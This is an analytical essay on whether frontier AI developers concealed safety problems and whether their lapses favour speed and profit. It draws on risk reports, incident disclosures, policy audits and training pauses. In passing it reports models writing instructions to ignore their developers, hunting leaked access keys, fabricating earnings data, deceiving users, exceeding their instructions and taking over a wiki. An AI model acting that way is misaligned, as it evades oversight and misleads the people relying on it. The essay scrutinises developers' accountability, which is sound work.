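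The evidence for concealment at xAI is weak. Nobody has disproved the company's explanations, but outsiders have not been able to test them. A log of who made and approved the February and May edits to the instructions would help them do so, and would take minutes to read.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed

In mid-August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". METR read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

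METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold.

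The public sentence doesn't directly contradict the private one, since Anthropic's best guess was below two, but it omits the uncertainty. Some readers would have reacted quite differently to "probably just under two, possibly over". Whoever prepared the public version had the private one to work from, so ignorance is a poor explanation. A careless edit is more plausible, because someone removing confidential figures could have removed the caveat with them. The drafts would show whether the caveat was cut for that reason or because it was unwelcome.

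METR (2026) had also warned Anthropic in May, when it found that the company's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR objected that a staff survey had too few respondents and that an argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic therefore had less excuse for imprecision in August.

However, METR knew about the private wording only because Anthropic had disclosed it. METR's access to the company's data began on 12 August, so Anthropic was giving METR the evidence against its own sentence in the same week that the press reported it. Companies that want to hide a doubt don't usually invite an outsider to read about it and publish an assessment. McCandlish, who is now responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, wrote afterwards that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

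Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report, which it said was to avoid speeding up other developers. METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, and added that the details were commercially sensitive.

The reason is plausible but also convenient, because a company that only wants to stay ahead would withhold methods that speed up research, just as a company that fears an AI race would. But the redaction was announced, so readers know that something is missing, and METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can discount the report accordingly, whereas readers of the August report had no reason to suspect a missing caveat.

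Anthropic had been less restrictive shortly before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could have vetoed the review altogether but redacted nothing. This is only mild evidence of openness, because those reviewers had worked only from the internal risk report and so had fewer secrets to reveal.

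A better check would be whether the redactions fell more heavily on alarming than on reassuring evidence. Only someone who has full access and doesn't answer to Anthropic could check this for the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises the company for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions in exchange for it, but argues that Congress should ask to see the full report.

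### Whether disclosure under scrutiny shows candour

Unlike its rivals, OpenAI has promised deadlines for reporting its models' misbehaviour. It announced them on 16 September 2026 and published reports of six incidents the same day.

The timing invites suspicion. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company didn't immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but, Fortune reports, would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did so before the story appeared. On 10 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that a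 Senate subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face breach.

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki by saying that it had classed the episode as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, and not as a security breach. It had a procedure for announcing breaches but none for misalignment. This explanation is believable, and it resembles the confusion between research and security teams before the Hugging Face attack. But the people who ran the wiki had the same claim to be told whichever category OpenAI chose.

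The date of OpenAI's announcement is weak evidence of its motive, because a company with nothing to hide and a company under pressure would both have published something that September. The content is better evidence. All six incidents involved training runs or unreleased research models, and outsiders would probably never have discovered most of them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one model that wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and another that searched for leaked access keys and made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. A company that was admitting only what reporters already knew would not have disclosed these. OpenAI was slow to disclose some of the incidents, though, as the earliest dated from the previous October.

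The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Australia about it six days earlier. There was a good reason to wait in this case. The Australian agency had confirmed the flaw only on 15 September, and publishing it before the repair could have helped other intruders. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

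OpenAI's new procedure lets any employee flag a suspected incident. Safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving third parties, go on a slower track, and legal or security obligations can delay publication further. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

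Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Canberra. But a break-in at a government agency would have gone on the slower track because it involves a third party. The short deadlines therefore cover the incidents that embarrass OpenAI least and leave out those that affect someone else. There are sound reasons for taking longer to tell the public about a third party's weaknesses, but they don't justify taking longer to tell the third party. A separate deadline for notifying victims would fix this.

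Outsiders can check the existing deadlines only if each report gives the date on which an employee first flagged the case. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own standard that decisions about AI should draw on evidence outsiders "can examine for themselves". The appeal to senior leaders is also a weak safeguard when they are the people with most to lose from publication. But the deadlines are a public promise, so breaking them would be much easier to recognise as a failure than the silence over the wiki was.

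Disclosure under scrutiny shows some candour when it reveals more than the scrutiny would have uncovered. OpenAI's first six reports meet that standard. Whether they mark a lasting change will be clearer once reporters and senators have lost interest, because continuing to publish will then harm the company more than stopping would.

### Ranking the cases

The table below ranks cases by how strong the evidence is that somebody knowingly withheld or misstated something, regardless of the harm it did. The exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic have separate rows because the evidence differs.

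| Case | Evidence for concealment | Most useful missing record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Strong against the company, inconclusive against Altman | Messages about who wanted the secrecy clause and who explained it to him |
| Anthropic's exit agreements | Strong for the clauses, disputed for the later statement | The standard texts |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Moderate, for a small omission | Drafts showing who removed the caveat |
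| OpenAI's Medicare breach | Fairly weak | Messages from 12 August to 10 September |
| xAI's explanations for Grok | Weak | The log of edits and approvals |

Hanlon's razor is least useful for the exit agreements. People at both companies wrote an obligation to keep quiet into them, so carelessness isn't an adequate explanation and shouldn't be presumed. The razor works best for Grok and the Medicare breach, where carelessness explains everything made public so far, though in both cases the company holds the records needed to test that explanation.

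The risk report and the Medicare breach are the hardest to rank against each other. The Medicare delay was more serious, since it left a government server exposed for a month. But two versions of the report show that Anthropic knew of the doubt it left out, while nothing yet shows that anyone at OpenAI decided to delay telling Australia. A single message from August suggesting that OpenAI hold the news until attention to the Hugging Face story had faded would put the Medicare breach near the top of the table.

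## Whether developers' safety failures favour speed and profit

Most of those cases have a plausible innocent explanation, so it helps to look at many failures together. A shopkeeper who is bad at arithmetic should give customers too much change about as often as too little. If the mistakes nearly always favour the shopkeeper, customers have reason to doubt that bad arithmetic is the cause, even though they can't prove that any one mistake was deliberate.

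### Which way errors should fall

A merely careless developer should sometimes make mistakes that delay its releases or raise its costs. It might postpone a launch because it misread a harmless test result as dangerous, or pay for the same test twice because two teams didn't talk. The commercial pressure that the race models describe would instead push errors towards earlier releases and lower costs.

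Suppose outsiders identify 20 errors at one developer, and 15 of them saved it time or money. If each error had been as likely to save time or money as not, 15 or more would do so only about 2% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but commercial pressure is not the only alternative.

Outsiders are less likely to hear about a developer's overcautious errors than its hasty ones. Suppose a developer made 40 errors, 20 hasty and 20 overcautious. Outsiders hear about 15 of the hasty ones, because those hurt somebody or broke a promise, but only five of the overcautious ones, because few people outside the company can tell that a launch should have come sooner. They would see a 15 to 5 split even though the company had no bias towards haste.

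Careless haste also tends to produce errors in one direction. People in a hurry may forget a test, which saves time, but they rarely run an extra one by mistake. Companies also rarely publish a safety policy three months early by accident. We should therefore expect ordinary carelessness to produce a one-sided record of such errors. Checking whether failures favour speed and profit is more useful for judgement calls that could go either way, such as interpreting an ambiguous result, choosing the point at which a model counts as dangerous, or rewriting a promise.

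A clear lean towards speed in such judgements would be evidence against the innocent carelessness, favouring no particular outcome, that people assume when they apply Hanlon's razor. It wouldn't prove bad faith, since motivated reasoning can produce the same lean without anyone deciding to put profit first.

### Studies of many promises

Systematic studies partly avoid the problem with headlines, because the researchers choose what to check and check every company for it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded the 16 companies that had made eight safety commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of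 the time, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Some of the details look like effects of commercial pressure. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since such reports also serve as advertising. Only two, Google and Inflection, showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority.

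Other details don't fit a pure profit motive. Companies that make images or audio averaged 84% on labelling AI-generated content, which probably wins them few customers. The lowest scores, about 17% on average, were for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) Weights are among a developer's most valuable assets, so a company that cared only about profit would guard them closely against theft. The low scores probably reflect secrecy more than neglect, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements. Some of the 16 companies also barely develop models of their own.

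In the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, with a score of 2.66 according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the index itself, Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for sharing information and its worst a D+ for existential safety, which covers how a company plans to keep control of far more powerful systems.

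Low grades are weak evidence that safety failures favour speed and profit, because a disorganised company would get them too. The more relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger lines. The companies could have tightened their pledges just as easily. Some made their restraint depend on what competitors do, which is close to an admission that competition was the reason for the change.

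The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. The evidence ends just before the summer of 2026, when two of the four companies paused some of their training.

The most direct evidence on whether developers' safety failures favour speed and profit comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an audit of how developers have rewritten their safety policies. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven developers, matching each promise in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one. Of the 306 existing promises that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document or a non-binding section. Weakening was the more common direction in nine of the 12 pairs. The exceptions were one revision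 each by Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new promises. If all of them count as strengthening, weakened promises make up only about 48% of all the changes, roughly what unbiased revision would produce. But a third of the new promises came from a single revision by Meta, and excluding Meta raises the weakened share to 55%. A new promise to publish a document also isn't necessarily worth as much as an old promise to stop training.

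Old promises can also weaken for an innocent reason. The first safety policies covered tests and safeguards that nobody had tried to run at scale, and a company that promises too much at the start will mostly reduce its commitments as it learns what is feasible. This explains, without assuming bad faith, why the changes tend to favour speed and profit, but it doesn't rule out cost as a factor.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the developer's own account of the revision. By a strict standard, they couldn't for 70% of the weakened promises, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu considers a possible explanation from Vaughan's work on Challenger, that the people who write the list of changes in a large organisation leave things out because they don't see everything that changed. But that should affect good and bad news equally, and the omissions were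 more common for bad news. Zhu does not infer intent, and suggests that the writers may just be keen to publicise the new measures.

The audit's main weakness is its coding. Claude models helped with the first classification and did all the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models classified the direction of 50 sampled changes similarly, but they might make the same errors. An independent human check would be especially useful because Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies in the audit.

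### Four particular promises

Some safety promises have failed publicly, so outsiders can ask who gained. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

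The computing power that the team didn't get was available for products and other research. If Fortune's sources are right, managers knew what the team wanted and refused its requests because they preferred to use the chips elsewhere, so carelessness explains very little of the shortfall. They may honestly have thought the other work mattered more. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across the company, and Altman conceded that there was a lot more to do. A defender could argue that OpenAI hasn't strictly broken its promise, since it had been vague about how to count the 20% and the four years don't end until July 2027.

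Google's failure was smaller. In 2023, it and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including safety test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish the model card, a short summary of the model's tests and limits, until about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first release was experimental. That doesn't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available, also had no card when the news site TechCrunch asked about it that April.

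Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report* accuses Google of a wider pattern of releases without safety documents. It also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who points out that each company decides "whether or when" to publish such a report. Google gained some time because the launch didn't have to wait for the document. Google said it had tested the model beforehand. If so, the public went without the safety information for three weeks, but no testing was skipped. Publishing a document late is also an error that tends to favour speed, even when nobody intends it.

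xAI's late safety policy is similar. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers promised to publish safety policies by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft on 10 February and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed without comment from the company, and the new version appeared in August. In the meantime xAI had released Grok 4, its most powerful model at that point, with only the draft in place.

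xAI avoided having to hold Grok 4 to a finished policy, but it isn't clear that it gained much from this. In Zhu's audit, the August version weakened 17 of the draft's promises, strengthened 10 and added seven, so xAI didn't obviously use the extra months to make the policy laxer or stricter. A small, fast-growing company could easily have missed the date through disorganisation, and carelessness is probably the best explanation. It is harder to excuse xAI for publishing no account of what it changed in any of the four revisions that Zhu examined.

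Anthropic's case is the most important because the company changed its promise deliberately and explained why. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and to retest them at least every three months. In October 2024 it extended that interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced staff to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. This is a believable example of learning from experience, since a hurried test can be worse than a later one, but the change also saved the company work.

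Version 3.0, published in February 2026, loosened the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. The change let Anthropic keep training when the old policy would have required it to stop. Anthropic also added promises, including the regular risk reports that METR has since reviewed. Zhu counted 56 promises that Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated in this revision, four that it strengthened and 26 that it added.

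A company that says "we have learned more" may have learned that a safeguard doesn't work, or that keeping a promise puts it at a disadvantage when rivals haven't made the same one. Lessons about safeguards should lead it to tighten some promises and loosen others, because experience will also reveal unexpected dangers, whereas lessons about competition only lead it to loosen them. Kaplan's reason was mainly about competition. It may still be a good reason, since a pause by one company might achieve little, but competitors were already racing in 2023 when Anthropic made the promise.

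Hanlon's razor does not help explain this case, because Anthropic made the decision deliberately and said openly that competition influenced it. People can agree on the motive and still disagree about whether the decision was right. Anthropic was less open about the details of the revision. Zhu found that the company usually publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version but did not do so for this revision, its largest, and that Anthropic's account gave no indication of 27 of the 86 changes.

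### Caution that cost something

Developers sometimes make large sacrifices for safety, so pressure for speed and profit does not always determine what they do. Whether they make those sacrifices before anyone is watching is more revealing.

| Decision | Timing | Public pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the first Claude for research | Spring 2022 to early 2023 | Very little |
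| Anthropic starts moving about 150 product engineers to security | April 2026 | Before the July incidents |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Began by 30 July 2026 | Days after the Hugging Face breach became public |
| OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | 7 August 2026 | High, but an internal test was the trigger |
| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | After incidents reported in late July 2026 | High |
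| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | Very high, but not about this model |

The earliest example is the best evidence that a developer can put caution first without outside pressure. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It said in 2023 that it had chosen to use the model for safety research and had begun to release it only once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Being first to market with a popular chatbot proved enormously valuable, though Anthropic could not have been sure of that in advance. The company was also much smaller then and had no large customers to disappoint.

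OpenAI's pause came after a disaster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company describes the burden on its research as great. Its new monitoring alone uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses.

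Altman had mentioned the pause by 30 July, when Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) appeared. The breach was public by then, but California had not yet opened its formal investigation. OpenAI staff were also signing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. More than 1,100 employees of four developers signed it, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. The published dates are too imprecise to show whether the letter or the breach mattered more.

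The decision to slow Astra is better evidence because it was a judgement call. On 6 August, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's safety policy then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. A developer that wanted to avoid a delay could have called the tests inconclusive and continued, but OpenAI treated the uncertainty as a reason to slow down. Later tests confirmed that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold.

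This happened less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face accident, when a second accident would have been extremely damaging. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released the model in September. Still, a written rule worked as intended. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the policy that contains the rule (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Whether the new version would have slowed Astra sooner, later or not at all will help show if safety failures favour speed and profit.

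Anthropic's pause is harder to interpret. On 14 August it said that it did not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them during a British government test. It told Axios that it had used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). A company that wanted credit for caution would normally have announced the pause when it began. But Anthropic disclosed its pause only after OpenAI had announced one, so it may have wanted to avoid looking less careful than its rival.

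In the same August report, Anthropic wrote that it had no current plans to release a stronger model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company relies on the model "heavily" for coding, generating data and work that agents do on their own. By not releasing it, Anthropic gives up sales but keeps much of the benefit to its research. Strangers can't misuse the model, but the model itself could still do something harmful. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged in November that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

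OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so the company wasn't using it for publicity. There is also no sign that an outsider had asked OpenAI to drop this particular model, whose faults were not public. However, the company faced a Senate investigation and several other inquiries that month, and the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the decision within a broader industry push to slow down.

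Safety and profit didn't conflict very sharply in this case, because few businesses want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. The cost of the cancellation was also limited. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before. The replacement model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI lost perhaps a month or so of sales of a better model, which matters in such a competitive market but isn't ruinous.

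Some errors on the side of caution get almost no attention. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the model's safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems, and would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted. Each task wrongly blocked loses the company some goodwill and perhaps a sale. A count of safety errors that left out such errors would make developers look more biased towards speed than they are.

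Most of the expensive caution in the record came after July 2026. Incentives could explain that timing, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and another serious incident could have spoiled the sale. The caution may also have been sincere, since the breach taught the companies something about the danger. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Commercial pressure can therefore favour caution when accidents and resignations become expensive enough.

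### What staff report about priorities

Employees can see decisions that are hidden from outsiders. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

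People who give up well-paid jobs to issue a warning are probably sincere, but they may be wrong about why their managers acted as they did. Robinson's job gave him a good view of how OpenAI handled evidence about safety, so his opinion deserves more weight than most. But calling a culture broken leaves open whether managers override warnings or lose track of them. Coxon knew Anthropic from the inside but was judging OpenAI as an outsider.

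Others have stayed and talked to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Their testimony is mostly a forecast of what executives will do, so it is weaker evidence than an account of a particular decision, such as the reply two OpenAI employees reportedly received when they asked for closer monitoring.

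Some insiders told Mills that the problem of controlling the new models is fixable, while others thought companies should stop training new ones altogether. If well-informed researchers disagree this much, an executive who approves a release may honestly believe the optimists, even if they turn out to be wrong. That belief would look less honest if the executive sided with the pessimists only when no launch was at stake.

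The companies dispute the charge. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. After Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised not to give in to business or political pressure, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. The speakers have an obvious interest in making these statements, but an auditor could check the claim about the delay.

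Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", and their companies endorsed the letter within hours, so the disagreements are not simply between worried staff and complacent bosses. But a company gives up much less by signing a letter that asks for common rules than by slowing down alone.

Staff testimony is also a skewed sample. People who think their employer is behaving well have little reason to call a reporter, and those who stay often own shares and may not want to harm the company. People leave for mixed reasons, too. An Anthropic researcher who left in February 2026 amid warnings about AI did so partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). An anonymous survey of everyone who works on safety at a developer would be more informative than resignations, especially if it covered specific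 decisions.

### Counting decisions instead of scandals

The best evidence would be a complete list of one developer's judgement calls about safety over a couple of years, including those that never became public. Each entry would give the date, the options, the time and money each would require, the test results, who decided and who objected. The list would have to include requests for delay that managers refused, requests for computing power that they refused or granted, and launches that they postponed for no good reason. Independent reviewers would then judge which option the evidence had supported, without knowing which one the company chose.

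Suppose the reviewers examined 400 decisions and found 60 clear errors. If 32 favoured speed and 28 favoured caution, the company would look careless but not biased. If 52 favoured speed, pressure would be a much better explanation than carelessness, because the 60 would include the overcautious errors that usually stay hidden.

The dates of the errors would allow a further check. Busy people make more mistakes, so errors should rise before a launch at any company. But if tiredness were the only cause, judgement calls should still go wrong in both directions, in about the same proportion as in quieter months. Suppose errors in favour of speed made up 55% of the total in ordinary months and 90% in the weeks after a rival released a better model. Carelessness alone would not easily explain that increase.

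Nobody outside the companies can compile such a list now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside assessments of whether developers follow their safety policies are still limited, partly because little information is public and no standard external audits exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information verify developers' claims about safety and security. Those auditors could examine release decisions as well as models if their terms of reference allowed it, but METR's terms at OpenAI did not. They would also need developers to record their reasons at the time, because a decision that turned out badly nearly always looks rushed afterwards.
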